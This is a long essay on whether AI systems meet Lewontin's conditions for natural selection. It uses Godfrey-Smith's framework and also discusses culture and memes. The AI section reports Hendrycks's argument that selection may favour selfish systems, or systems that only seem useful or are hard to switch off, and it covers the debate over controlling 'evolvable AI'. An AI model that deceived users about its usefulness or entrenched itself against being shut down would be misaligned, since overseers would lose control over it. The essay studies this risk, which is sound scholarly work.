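# Is AI a Darwinian Population? Paradigm and Marginal Cases of Natural Selection

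## Natural selection and why AI seems to qualify

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because their carriers survive and reproduce at different rates. Charles Darwin described it in 1859 to explain how plants and animals come to fit their surroundings, and biologists still use it to explain complex organs such as eyes and brains. But the process does not require living matter. Biologists, philosophers and social scientists have applied the idea to molecules, cells, languages, business firms and religions, and the English novelist Samuel Butler applied it to machines in 1863.

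Researchers have recently argued over whether natural selection applies to artificial intelligence. AI systems differ from one another, people copy some of them far more than others, and new systems retain many features of older ones. If that is enough for natural selection, what future AI is like may depend on which systems spread as well as on what their makers intend.

### Lewontin's conditions

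The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with a herd of deer in which some are faster than others at escaping predators. Other things being equal, the faster deer leave more offspring, which tend to be fast as well. Over generations, the average speed of the herd rises, although no individual deer has become faster.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known general summary of what is going on in such a case. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

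1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents' contributions to future generations correlate with those of their offspring (fitness is heritable).

Lewontin later wrote a second version, which philosophers usually quote from a 1985 book. The variation condition is unchanged. The heredity condition now requires that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The fitness condition requires that different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations. Lewontin called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection.

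The important change is that the 1970 version required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring, while the later one requires only that some trait does. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, selection makes the population taller. This is true even if everyone reproduces equally in the next generation, so that the offspring of tall parents inherit no reproductive advantage.

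The later version also has a weakness, because it counts offspring and ignores time. If two types of cell reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days, every cell leaves exactly two offspring, so the types have equal fitness under the 1985 wording. But after ten days, a single fast cell has 1,024 descendants and a single slow cell has 32. This is plainly natural selection, and the 1970 wording can accommodate it because it refers to rates.

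Both versions leave out much that people associate with Darwin. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin allowed for cultural as well as genetic transmission. They don't require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates will change in proportion even when there is surplus food. On Godfrey-Smith's reading, new variation doesn't have to be random, and it makes no difference in principle whether humans do the selecting.

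Lewontin's most striking example involves no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced new strands, some of which were copied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, and with enough building blocks and enzyme, the ratio of mutant to original RNA would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour.

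The three conditions do not quite guarantee change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes the point in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* with a population of two large and two small individuals. To put numbers on it, let one large individual leave two large offspring and the other leave a single small one, while one small individual leaves a small offspring and the other leaves none. Large individuals have done better, and offspring mostly resemble their parents, but the new generation again has two of each. The Price equation, a general accounting identity for evolutionary change, separates the two effects:

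Δz̄ = Cov(z, w) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the trait (say 2 for large and 1 for small), z̄ is its average, and w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The first term on the right measures how much reproduction covaries with the trait. The second measures how far offspring differ from their parents in the trait, weighted by the parents' number of offspring. In this population the first term is +0.25 and the second is −0.25, so the average doesn't change. The conditions are therefore best read as describing when selection occurs, while the outcome also depends on other processes. A collection of things that meets the conditions is a Darwinian population in the minimal sense.

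### Fitness, drift and cumulative selection

Biologists use "fitness" to mean either the number of offspring an individual actually leaves (realized fitness) or the number it would be expected to leave given its traits and surroundings (expected fitness). An organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected fitness of five, whichever number it ends up leaving.

Organisms can leave more or fewer offspring than expected because of luck. If lightning kills the fastest deer, the herd's average speed falls even though speed was an advantage. This kind of accidental change is called drift. Lewontin's 1985 wording does not separate drift from selection, since it refers only to who left more offspring. Godfrey-Smith is somewhat suspicious of a sharp line between them, because "accidents" have ordinary physical causes too. He thinks cases differ in how much pattern there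 is in who does well and who does badly.

One round of selection changes only the proportions of types that already exist. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries concluded that selection was merely a sieve and that mutation, the appearance of new heritable variants, did the creative work. *Evolution and Natural Selection* contains a reply that is very important for the case of AI. Suppose one last mutation would produce an eye, but only in animals that already have all the other necessary genes, and that it has a one in a million chance of occurring at each birth. If ten animals with those other genes are born in each generation, the eye will take about 100,000 generations to appear. If selection has already made those genes common because they were useful for something else, and a million such animals are born in each generation, the eye will take about one generation. Selection doesn't cause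 the mutation, but it makes the eye appear sooner by increasing the number of animals in which the mutation would produce one.

Cumulative selection is many rounds of selection in succession, each starting from the variants that the previous round made common. It allows natural selection to help explain how a complex trait came to exist, which is called an origin explanation. A distribution explanation takes the existing variants as given and explains why some became common and others rare. A process can support distribution explanations for a very long time without producing a new complex trait.

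### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI models are neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first and longest stage of training, pre-training, consists largely of predicting the next fragment of text. *Instrumental succession* likens pre-training to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, because people's word choices and combinations often become embedded in the model in proportion to their frequency.

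After training, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as legal documents or polite customer-service replies. The result is a derivative model. Developers also make derivative models by merging the weights of several models or compressing one into a smaller size. An adapter, which takes less computation to train, is a small set of additional weights that changes a large model's behaviour without altering the original weights. People can copy and exchange adapters separately from the model.

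Other changes involve no training. A prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it, including any standing instructions from the company that offers the product. An agent scaffold is the code, instructions, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web, writing a program and testing it. A running instance is one execution of a model. Thousands of instances can run from a single weights file at once, with different prompts and in different scaffolds.

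Almost everything in this inventory can vary, and people copy almost all of it. This makes an evolutionary reading tempting, and also means that "the population of AI systems" could refer to several quite different populations.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reject many of the conclusions he drew from this, but they commend him for using a rigorous definition, unlike earlier writers, who talked loosely about machines evolving. Hendrycks wrote mainly about future AI agents, though he took many of his examples from existing technology.

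On variation, he argued that there will be many AI agents with different goals, pictures of the world and abilities to plan. Demand would produce these differences, because companies want systems that maximize profit, armed forces want systems for defence, and individuals want to fine-tune a general assistant to their own needs. Groups of differing models also tend to predict more accurately than a single model, which gives developers a technical reason to keep several.

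Hendrycks called the heredity condition "retention" and set a low bar for it. Developers can copy an agent or customize an earlier version, and agents may one day imitate other agents or design their own successors. In his view, even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because companies reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He appealed to the Price equation, which requires some similarity between one round and the next but does not specify how that similarity arises.

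Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which an AI system propagates. Accurate, efficient and adaptable systems would find more users, and competitors would imitate them. Systems that only appear useful might also spread, as might those so embedded in daily operations that they are inconvenient to switch off. Differences in fitness can also arise inside a laboratory, before any product reaches a customer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats selecting candidate models based on evaluations as the counterpart of differential reproductive success.

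Hendrycks went on to infer that competition would favour selfish AI systems. That inference needs further premises, and one can accept that AI meets the three conditions without accepting it. His position on the conditions themselves is fairly cautious. The review answers that accompany his textbook, the AI Safety Book, describe AI development as "likely to fulfill" them.

According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), selection is routine in machine learning, but heritable variation "is not naturally present" in modern AI systems. Many models are monolithic entities that cannot generate variation by themselves, and they do not typically produce offspring by combining their parameters. This is a fair description of a single stored model, but it is less persuasive as an objection to Hendrycks, because Lewontin's conditions apply to populations and do not specify who or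 what must supply the variation. If a thousand developers each fine-tune the same model differently, the derivatives vary, they resemble their common source, and some gain more users and lead to more derivatives than others.

### How little it takes to pass

The conditions are a problem because so many things satisfy them. Digital photographs saved in two file formats, for example, vary because one format compresses pictures better than the other. A copy of a file normally has the same format as the original, so there is heredity, and it is unusually faithful. If smaller files are quicker to send, people will send them more often, so a trait of the files causes a difference in fitness. bturtel, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, also counts digital files as "replicators", Richard Dawkins's term for anything that gets copied.

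Even the simplest mathematical model of selection fits. The replicator dynamics assumes exact copying and gives the share p′ of type A in the next generation as

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

where p is A's present share and W_A and W_B are the average numbers of copies that each type leaves. If the better format starts with a tenth of all files and leaves three copies for every two of its rival, its share rises to one seventh in a single round, and it will approach the whole in time. For bacteria the assumption of exact copying is an idealization. For files it is close to the literal truth.

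But nobody would expect this process to produce a new kind of image compression. The copying makes one format common and the other rare, and a third format appears only if engineers design it. Most computer viruses are similar. Boudry and Friederich list them among the marginal cases of natural selection because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation or recombination. Selection provides a distribution explanation for both the formats and the viruses, but not an origin explanation. So the finding that AI meets Lewontin's conditions doesn't settle whether AI evolves more like deer or more like photograph formats.

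Much of the recent disagreement is about that difference of degree. In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They warned that such systems may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper. Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of this sort would be dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accepted the warning and asked for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system was evolvable enough to need controls.

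Lewontin's conditions do not supply a scale on which to set a threshold. Godfrey-Smith proposed a set of scales in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which arranges populations between "paradigm cases" of Darwinian evolution and "marginal cases", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Applying his approach to AI means asking how Darwinian AI is and in which respects, which is more demanding than asking whether natural selection is present.

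## Godfrey-Smith's scale from paradigm to marginal cases

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith starts by defining a Darwinian population permissively, as any collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. Each member is a Darwinian individual, which may be an organism, a gene, a cell or a group of organisms. This minimal concept covers roughly the same cases as Lewontin's conditions.

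The cells of a worker ant qualify as a Darwinian population. They divide, daughter cells resemble the cells they came from, mutations make some cells different from others, and some of those differences affect how often a cell divides. But they will not evolve into anything very new. The example comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, one of three reviewers in a symposium on Godfrey-Smith's book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. The symposium has the same title as the book and includes Godfrey-Smith's replies.

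Populations of ant colonies are a paradigm case, a Darwinian population in which selection can build complex new adaptations step by step. They have evolved castes, elaborate nests and the herding of aphids. A marginal case meets the minimal conditions only partly or approximately. Wolf packs may be one, since it is often unclear whether a pack has reproduced or some wolves have simply left it. Sterelny considers it a virtue of the framework that nobody has to decide whether packs pass a threshold. A population of packs could be marginal at one time, clearly Darwinian but minimal at another, and a paradigm case later still.

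### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

Godfrey-Smith gave up on a simple list of conditions for natural selection because of cases he collected in 2007, in which a population has variation, heredity and differences in fitness but does not change. Some of these cases are more troubling than a mere tendency for offspring to be smaller than their parents.

In a hypothetical population, three short individuals (height 1) and three tall ones (height 2) reproduce asexually. Each short individual has one short offspring. Two of the tall individuals have one tall offspring each, and the third has seven, of which four are tall and three short. Tall individuals have three times as many offspring as short ones on average, and most offspring are the same height as their parent. But the next generation has six short and six tall individuals, so average height is still 1.5.

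The usual measure of heritability does not reveal this. It is the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's average height from the parent's, and here it is about 0.86, which is high. But it counts each parent once, even though the one parent whose offspring often fail to resemble it produced more than half of the next generation.

The Price equation shows where the effect of selection went. With w as an individual's number of offspring and w̄ as the population's average, it reads:

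Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w(z′ − z)]/w̄

Here z is a parent's trait, z′ is the average trait of its offspring, and E is an average over all parents. The next generation's average is E[wz′]/w̄, because each parent counts once for every offspring it has. Subtracting the old average z̄, then adding and subtracting E[wz]/w̄, gives the two terms.

For the six individuals, the first term, which reflects selection, is +0.25 and the second, which reflects inheritance, is −0.25. The second term comes entirely from the parent with seven offspring.

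A population can also stay unchanged when both terms are zero. Suppose a population has one short, one medium and one tall individual. The short one has one short offspring and the tall one has one tall offspring, while the medium one has four: one short, two medium and one tall. Medium height gives a large reproductive advantage and heritability is exactly 1, but the three types remain equally common.

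Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to a genetic version of that example, which works even if selection and inheritance don't happen to balance. If medium individuals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring will receive the same version from both parents and will be short or tall. Selection for medium height can then hold the population in a stable state indefinitely.

A trait can also change in a population without selection on that trait. Tall individuals may have more offspring by accident, or because tallness is correlated with another trait that increases reproduction. The Price equation shows the same positive covariance in either case. To address this, Godfrey-Smith added a causal requirement in 2007 that variation in the trait must be partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. He conceded that this might seem crude, because it only distinguishes some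 causal role from none.

Godfrey-Smith concluded that people had expected one short formula to serve both as a recipe for predicting that a population will change and as a summary covering every genuine case of natural selection. This is difficult because a simple recipe leaves out some cases, and a complete summary does not predict much. In his 2009 book, he therefore analyses the clearest cases in detail and understands the others by how closely they resemble them.

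### Five scales for a population

The resemblance has several dimensions. Five of them describe the population, and one can imagine scoring each from zero to one.

H, the fidelity of heredity, is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Bacteria score high, because a dividing cell passes on an almost exact copy of its DNA. The first self-copying molecules probably scored low. If H is very low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Fidelity can also be too high, since perfect copying produces no new variants.

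V, the abundance of variation, is how much heritable difference the population contains and keeps producing. A large, sexually reproducing population usually scores high, because each birth combines the parents' genes in a new way. Stretches of DNA that are identical in every member of a species are at the low end, and selection can't act on them until a mutation occurs.

α, competition, is how far one individual's reproduction reduces another's. The brushtail possums on Black Mountain in Canberra compete with one another for territory and food. They rarely meet those on nearby Mount Ainslie, because part of the city lies between them, so α across the two hills is low. This makes α a partial answer to the question of what counts as one population. Sterelny calls it a first attempt, because some populations are more like chains. A tree competes with its neighbours and they compete with theirs,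 but two trees a kilometre apart have almost no effect on each other.

C, or continuity, is the degree to which small changes in an individual lead to only small changes in its fitness. Biologists picture this as a landscape where each possible design has a location and the height of the ground is its fitness. In Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's model of the evolution of the eye, each slight gain in sharpness of vision brings a slight gain in fitness, so the landscape is a smooth slope and C is high. The sickle-cell gene is more like a cliff, because in places with malaria one copy of the sickle variant protects a person from malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. When C is low across most of the landscape, a population tends to get stuck on a mediocre design, because the paths to better designs lead through worse ones.

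S, dependence on intrinsic character, is how far differences in reproduction depend on individuals' own traits rather than on location, circumstance or luck. A thing's intrinsic properties do not depend on the existence or arrangement of other things. Spiegelman's RNA scores high because a strand's own sequence largely determined how fast the enzyme copied it. Two nearly identical animals score low if lightning kills one and the other has many offspring.

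Cells in an animal's body are a more important case of low S. In many animals, a cell's position in the early embryo determines whether its descendants can become eggs or sperm. A cell elsewhere may acquire a mutation that makes it divide faster and become common in the body, but this does not help its descendants reach the next generation of animals.

Godfrey-Smith considers how selection could act on location, which can be inherited. Possums tend to live near their birthplace, so if one hillside is safer than another, a growing share of possums will live there. The population has then explored its surroundings and settled in the best parts. He thinks that little can happen beyond this kind of wandering if extrinsic features like location are most of what matters to reproductive success.

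The book's main diagram is a cube with H, C and S as its axes. Paradigm cases are in the corner where all three are high. Burian (2010), in a review also called *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, describes what happens as a population moves away from that corner. With high H but low C and S, circumstances determine which individuals survive, and the population drifts. With no heritability either, change becomes unpredictable and the population cannot sustain itself. On this account, drift and selection differ in degree, according to where a population lies on continuous scales, and are not opposing forces. The yes-or-no causal requirement of 2007 lacked this refinement.

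### Three scales for reproduction

Assigning these scores requires telling individuals apart and identifying which is the parent of which, and this can be hard. The trunks in a grove of quaking aspen grow from a shared root system, so a new trunk could be an offspring or just more of the same tree. Godfrey-Smith therefore uses three further scales for things made of reproducing parts.

B, the bottleneck, is the degree to which a new individual starts out small and simple. A mutation in a fertilized egg ends up in nearly every cell of the animal that grows from it, so it can affect the whole body. When a large group founds a new one, a mutation in one member affects only part of the new group.

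G, reproductive specialization, is the degree to which only some parts (the germ line) can reproduce, and not the rest (the soma). I, integration, is the degree to which the parts depend on one another and act as a whole. Signs of integration include division of labour and maintaining a boundary between inside and outside.

The table gives rough placings for the four standard examples. Volvox is a green alga that forms hollow balls of cells.

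| | B | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | High: starts as one cell | High: only eggs and sperm found new humans | High: organs cannot live apart |
| Volvox | High: a new ball grows from one reproductive cell | High: most cells swim and never reproduce | Intermediate: few kinds of cell |
| Aspen spreading by its roots | Low: a new trunk sprouts from many-celled tissue | Low: many parts can give rise to new shoots | Intermediate: shared roots, but a trunk can survive alone |
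| Buffalo herd | Low: a new herd starts with many animals | Low: most adults can breed | Low: an animal can leave and join another herd |

Humans are in the paradigm corner. Dennett observes that humans, oaks and Volvox have similarities in this space that aspens and buffalo herds do not share.

The three scales also explain how selection can weaken in a population. The ancestors of animal cells were free-living organisms that competed with one another. When such cells evolved into parts of bodies, a germ line kept most of them from contributing to the next generation and they competed less, so both S and α fell for populations of cells. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinizing. Cells became worse Darwinian individuals as animals became better ones, although cancer cells partly reverse the change.

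### How the scales relate to the Price equation

V and S both bear on the first term of the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and offspring number. This covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope that predicts offspring number from the trait, so it is zero if the trait does not vary. S concerns whether the slope is due to the trait itself or to luck. α affects the covariance less directly, because the same advantage leads to larger differences in offspring number when one individual's gain is another's loss.

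H bears on the second term. Suppose that every parent's offspring fall back some of the way towards the population average, so that z′ = z̄ + h(z − z̄). The second term then cancels a share 1 − h of the first, and the equation becomes:

Δz̄ = h Cov(w, z)/w̄

If h is 1, the whole effect of selection reaches the next generation. If h is 0, none of it does.

C does not appear in either term because the equation describes a single interval, and C affects which later variants will be improvements. The equation is not always useful for predicting this because, as *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out, its output often cannot serve as the input for a further step. B, G and I matter before any calculation because they help determine which things have a w and a z.

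Even the split between the two terms is partly a choice, because differences in reproduction affect both. The second term weights parents by their number of offspring. The philosopher Samir Okasha preferred a version whose key quantity is the covariance between a parent's fitness and its offspring's average trait. Godfrey-Smith objected that this covariance can be positive even when all the parents are the same height, which makes selection on height impossible.

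### Distribution and origin explanations

A population far from the paradigm corner can still support distribution explanations, which account for how common existing variants are. One round of unequal copying is enough, even if the next round undoes it. An origin explanation of a complex trait needs a long series of rounds, each preserving the changes from earlier ones, so the population must score high on several scales at once.

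A calculation shows how high H must be for this. Suppose a complex trait depends on 20 separate improvements, and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving when an individual reproduces. About 98% of offspring will have all 20. If the chance is 90%, only about 12% will. Suppose also that individuals with the full set have two offspring each and their rivals have one. At 99.9%, they leave an average of 1.96 offspring with the full set, so the trait spreads. At 90%, they leave only 0.24, and the trait breaks down even though it doubles the number of offspring.

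The other scales matter for similar reasons. If V is too low, the next improvement never arises. If C is low, a change that would have been useful later is harmful now and disappears. If S is low, individuals with improvements are no more likely to reproduce than those without them. α matters because, in a population of limited size, the improved type can become numerous only by displacing the others.

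A high score on one scale does little by itself. The biologist David Queller suggested treating genes as Darwinian individuals and defining a gene, in most cases, as a single position in the DNA. Copying is extremely faithful at that level. But Godfrey-Smith points out in his reply that each such population can contain only four types, one for each chemical letter of DNA. Once all four exist, no new type can appear. Selection can still make one letter common and another rare, but however long it continues, it cannot support an origin explanation.

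Sterelny raises the opposite objection, that something can be complex and well adapted without being a paradigm Darwinian individual. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and some also feed them. The ants protect the tree from plant-eating animals. This combination of tree and ants hardly reproduces as a unit, because the trees and ant colonies reproduce separately and a young acacia is colonized by whichever ants happen to arrive. Sterelny argues that if the distinction between minimal and paradigm populations is supposed to show where complexity can arise, it does so only partly.

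Godfrey-Smith answered by dividing origin explanations into direct and co-evolutionary ones. In a direct explanation, a single Darwinian population changes until new kinds of individual appear in it. In a co-evolutionary explanation, two or more populations evolve as parts of each other's environments, and their members combine into something new. Ants and acacias are both good Darwinian individuals, so selection can explain the traits of each and thereby their combination.

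This seems right, but it qualifies the claim that complexity needs near-paradigm conditions. Those conditions apply to the populations that evolve, and the complex thing that results may not be a member of any of them. The ants and acacias together also still differ from a true individual. Some acacia ants remove nearly all of their tree's buds, which effectively sterilizes it. Godfrey-Smith imagines ants that find their tree's offspring, protect them and later move in. If the ants and trees came to depend on each other for reproduction, the pair could start to evolve as a unit, and he would expect more complex adaptation from that pair than from the present one.

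### Are the scales independent and measurable?

The scales are not independent. O'Connor (2012), in a third review called *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that a higher G for animals means a lower S for their cells. When copying errors are the main source of new variants, a higher H means a lower V. In the example of the six short and tall individuals, the degree of heredity that mattered depended on who reproduced, so even H is not always separable from fitness. The scales are still useful for comparison, but this dependence means their scores cannot be added up to give a degree of Darwinism.

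Measurement is a harder problem. Some of a population's traits may be much more heritable than others, so it is not obvious whether H should be the average of their heritabilities, the minimum or something else. In reply to critics, Godfrey-Smith suggests "successive moves away from precision", perhaps to high, intermediate and low, or only high and low. He describes the space as a heuristic device and notes that a feature can be important even if no single number measures it.

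O'Connor does not think rough scores solve the problem. She imagines two populations. One has a moderately smooth fitness landscape throughout. In the other, half the landscape is flat, so that changes there make no difference to fitness, and half is rugged. Their average C could be the same, but they would evolve very differently, and calling one "high" and the other "low" would not describe how their evolution differs. Adding dimensions would help, but the space would lose the simplicity that makes it useful. Burian also thinks the framework needs far more development, although he expects it to yield proper measurements in some cases.

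O'Connor's objection is a good one, and it limits how the framework can be used. The framework can support a claim that a particular feature, such as a body cell's dependence on its position, keeps selection from building anything, but not a claim that one population scores 0.6 and another 0.4. A claim about a particular feature also has to state which trait and which population the score is about.

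### Who chose the paradigm?

Godfrey-Smith says he picks out paradigm cases by their ability to produce complex and novel adaptations, and then asks which features make this possible. He needs this defence because the framework would be of little interest if "paradigm" only meant "similar to an animal". But he does start from organisms, and Sterelny and Queller both think he undervalues cases that look less like them.

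Sterelny mainly criticizes S. A beaver's chances depend heavily on its dam and lodge, and a termite's on its mound and its relationships with other termites. These structures and relationships are not intrinsic properties of the animals, but they are the result of long and elaborate evolution. He proposes focusing on why offspring resemble their parents. Organisms control their internal conditions much better than their surroundings, so internal features usually develop more reliably. Where an animal can control its surroundings, as a beaver can, selection can improve those as well.

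Godfrey-Smith replied to a related example, a courtship display in which each bird's move triggers its partner's next one, so neither bird can perform its part alone. He concluded that the display is not a trait of any individual and that selection produced two interlocking sets of responses, one in each sex. The same approach might work for beavers, since the disposition to build good dams is intrinsic, while living behind one is not. But then the score for S depends on how one describes the trait. Sterelny's proposal avoids some of that difficulty, and the two agree about lightning and about possums on a safer hillside.

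Queller asks why genes should count as marginal when they seem to pass all five tests. Godfrey-Smith answers that one first has to say what a gene is. If genes are single positions in the DNA, they are easy to count, but their success depends mostly on other positions, so S is low. With only four types, it also barely makes sense to ask about C. If genes are longer stretches, S and C improve, but there is no definite number of genes, because stretches can overlap or contain one another. He thinks the second option is more promising for Queller's side. The scores therefore depend on how one divides the system into individuals.

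Queller and Dennett also disagree with Godfrey-Smith about whether to treat evolution as a contest between agents with their own interests. Queller defends the idea as a shortcut. For example, selection would not favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. Full siblings share half their genes by descent and half siblings a quarter, and ½ × 1 is less than ¼ × 3.

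Godfrey-Smith gives an example in which looking for a selfish beneficiary is misleading. In a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, two genes, A and B, each make their carriers produce a chemical that helps their neighbours. Producing it lowers the carrier's own fitness, and any organism with both genes dies. If carriers of A interact only with carriers of B, and organisms with neither gene interact only with each other, both genes spread, even though carriers of A never help each other. Someone who assumed that altruism survives only if it serves an underlying selfish entity would expect it to die out here.

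Dennett, who admired the book, wants more dimensions. One would run from differences in reproduction to differences in mere persistence. Things that persist can also change and accumulate new features, and Dennett thinks this must have happened before anything reproduced. Godfrey-Smith had said that persistence is less strongly linked to novelty than reproduction is, and Dennett complains that he gave no reason.

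The other dimension would run from material reproduction, in which part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring, to formal reproduction, in which only the structure carries over. To test Godfrey-Smith, Dennett imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer shuffles the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds DNA to match the result, and the DNA goes into an egg that develops into a baby. Godfrey-Smith accepted that the baby is their offspring, but not Dennett's further conclusion that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information. In his view, a computer is one way of recreating the parents' structure in a new individual, and most organisms do it in other ways.

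Sterelny defends a more restrictive position, which he calls the Williams-Dawkins Conjecture after the biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins. It holds that rich evolution requires highly faithful inheritance, and that every feasible form of such inheritance depends, directly or indirectly, on copying from a template, as DNA does. Godfrey-Smith had described imaginary organisms that digest their genes after growing up and rebuild them from their proteins just before reproducing, so they inherit traits without an unbroken chain of copies. Sterelny replies that such a system is probably chemically impossible, and Godfrey-Smith accepts this. The example still shows that evolution doesn't require template copying in principle. But if the conjecture is true, any population with a very high H has a copying mechanism at work either in the population itself or in the history of its inheritance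 system.

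## How culture and memes score on the same test

Theorists of cultural evolution use "culture" to mean whatever people learn from one another, such as words, recipes, tools and scientific theories. Darwin already thought natural selection could act on it. In *The Descent of Man*, he quoted Max Müller's remark that shorter and easier words constantly gain the upper hand over their rivals, and added that this was natural selection in the full sense.

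In 1976 Dawkins introduced the term "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind by being copied, as genes do through DNA. His examples included tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. *Darwinism Without Selection?* (Baravalle 2021) distinguishes this view from two looser ones. In the first, culture has no gene-like units but still meets Lewontin's conditions. In the second, it helps to study culture as a population of items whose frequencies change, but selection only occasionally causes those changes.

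### People or memes

In chapter 8 of his book, Godfrey-Smith considers two main candidates for a Darwinian population in culture, as Abrantes explains in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*. The first is a population of people who differ in their cultural traits. They reproduce biologically, and their children resemble them partly because children learn from their parents. Godfrey-Smith regards this as an ordinary application of Darwin's theory. The second is a population of the cultural items themselves. An item reproduces when one person acquires it from another, so it depends on machinery outside itself, as a virus depends on a cell.

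A habit can spread through a culture even though it reduces the number of children its carriers have. In the nineteenth century, the average number of children per Italian woman fell from about five to two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes how Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman explained this. Women with small families left fewer children, so if daughters had learned only from their mothers, selection would have kept families large. But women also learned from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation, which allowed the habit of having a small family to spread.

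This is horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between individuals that are not parent and offspring. It weakens the resemblance between parents and children, which is an obstacle to a Darwinian view of culture if the population consists of people. Critics often raise this objection, but it doesn't apply to a population of cultural items, because horizontal transmission is one of the ways those items reproduce.

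How Darwinian Godfrey-Smith considers cultural items depends on how people learn. Suppose three of a farmer's neighbours grew barley last year and a fourth grew rye and earned the most. A farmer who copies the most common behaviour will plant barley, while one who imitates the most successful neighbour will plant rye. A third farmer might work out that oats would have earned even more, given what the neighbours grew, and plant oats although no one nearby has.

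Godfrey-Smith thinks the behaviours form a Darwinian population only when individuals imitate their most successful neighbour. Last year's rye is then the parent of this year's rye, and over many seasons one planting could have a branching tree of descendants. The barley has no single parent because the farmer responded to the majority, and the oats have no parent at all. Godfrey-Smith imagines biological evolution producing these three ways of learning in that order, so that the behaviours would become Darwinian and later stop being Darwinian.

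*Darwinism and cultural change* (2012), a paper by Godfrey-Smith, holds that different patterns of explanation become relevant at different "grains" of analysis. He named three of these grains in his summary of a 2014 workshop in Santa Fe. The micro-level covers individual minds and conversations, the meso-level covers the spread of a new bow design or taboo through a society, and the macro-level covers whole cultures splitting or dying out.

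*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) uses a folktale to show that whether something reproduces can depend on the level of description. Suppose that everyone who remembers the tale tells it to six listeners on average, and that a listener has to hear it five times to remember it. At the finest grain, nothing reproduces, because memories lead to tellings and tellings lead to memories. But if one ignores the tellings, each memory leads to 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 new memories, a figure one can compare with that of a rival tale. This description omits the fact that listeners construct their memory from several tellings, and that tellers compose a new version each time instead of reciting a fixed text.

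### Items with many parents

People often learn the same thing from several others. Someone may come to believe in God because of one evangelist, two parents or a whole community, so there may be no earlier instance of the belief that counts as its parent.

Having several parents does not by itself make culture fail the test, since sexually reproducing animals have two. Nettle points out in *What is cultural evolution like?* that the Price equation can handle any number of parents, even if some have more influence than others. An individual's fitness is then its average influence on the next generation. But a person may strongly influence playground games and have no influence on science, so each person has a separate cultural fitness for every trait.

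Blending is a more serious problem because it reduces V, the abundance of variation. If every learner adopts the average of two randomly chosen people's ways of doing something, the variance halves each round. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth remains unless something replenishes it. Averaging also cancels individual mistakes, so it can keep a tradition stable while removing the differences that selection needs.

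Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2002 that a population can preserve its traditions even when individuals copy badly. Their model relies on conformist bias, a disproportionate tendency to adopt whatever is most common. Suppose 90% of potters use one method and 10% another, and learners misjudge which method a potter is using one time in ten. If each learner copies one randomly chosen potter, the common method falls to 82% in the next generation and keeps falling towards 50%. If each learner instead watches three potters and adopts the method that most of them seem to use, the common method rises to about 91% and settles near 94%.

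This answers the objection that culture needs exact replicators, but it has two drawbacks. Inheritance is now reliable for the population as a whole, but an individual potter's method still has no single parent. Conformity also protects bad traditions as effectively as good ones. In the same example, a better method that starts at 10% falls below 9% in one generation. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman similarly concluded that small families could not have become common in Italy if women had simply adopted the prevailing local preference.

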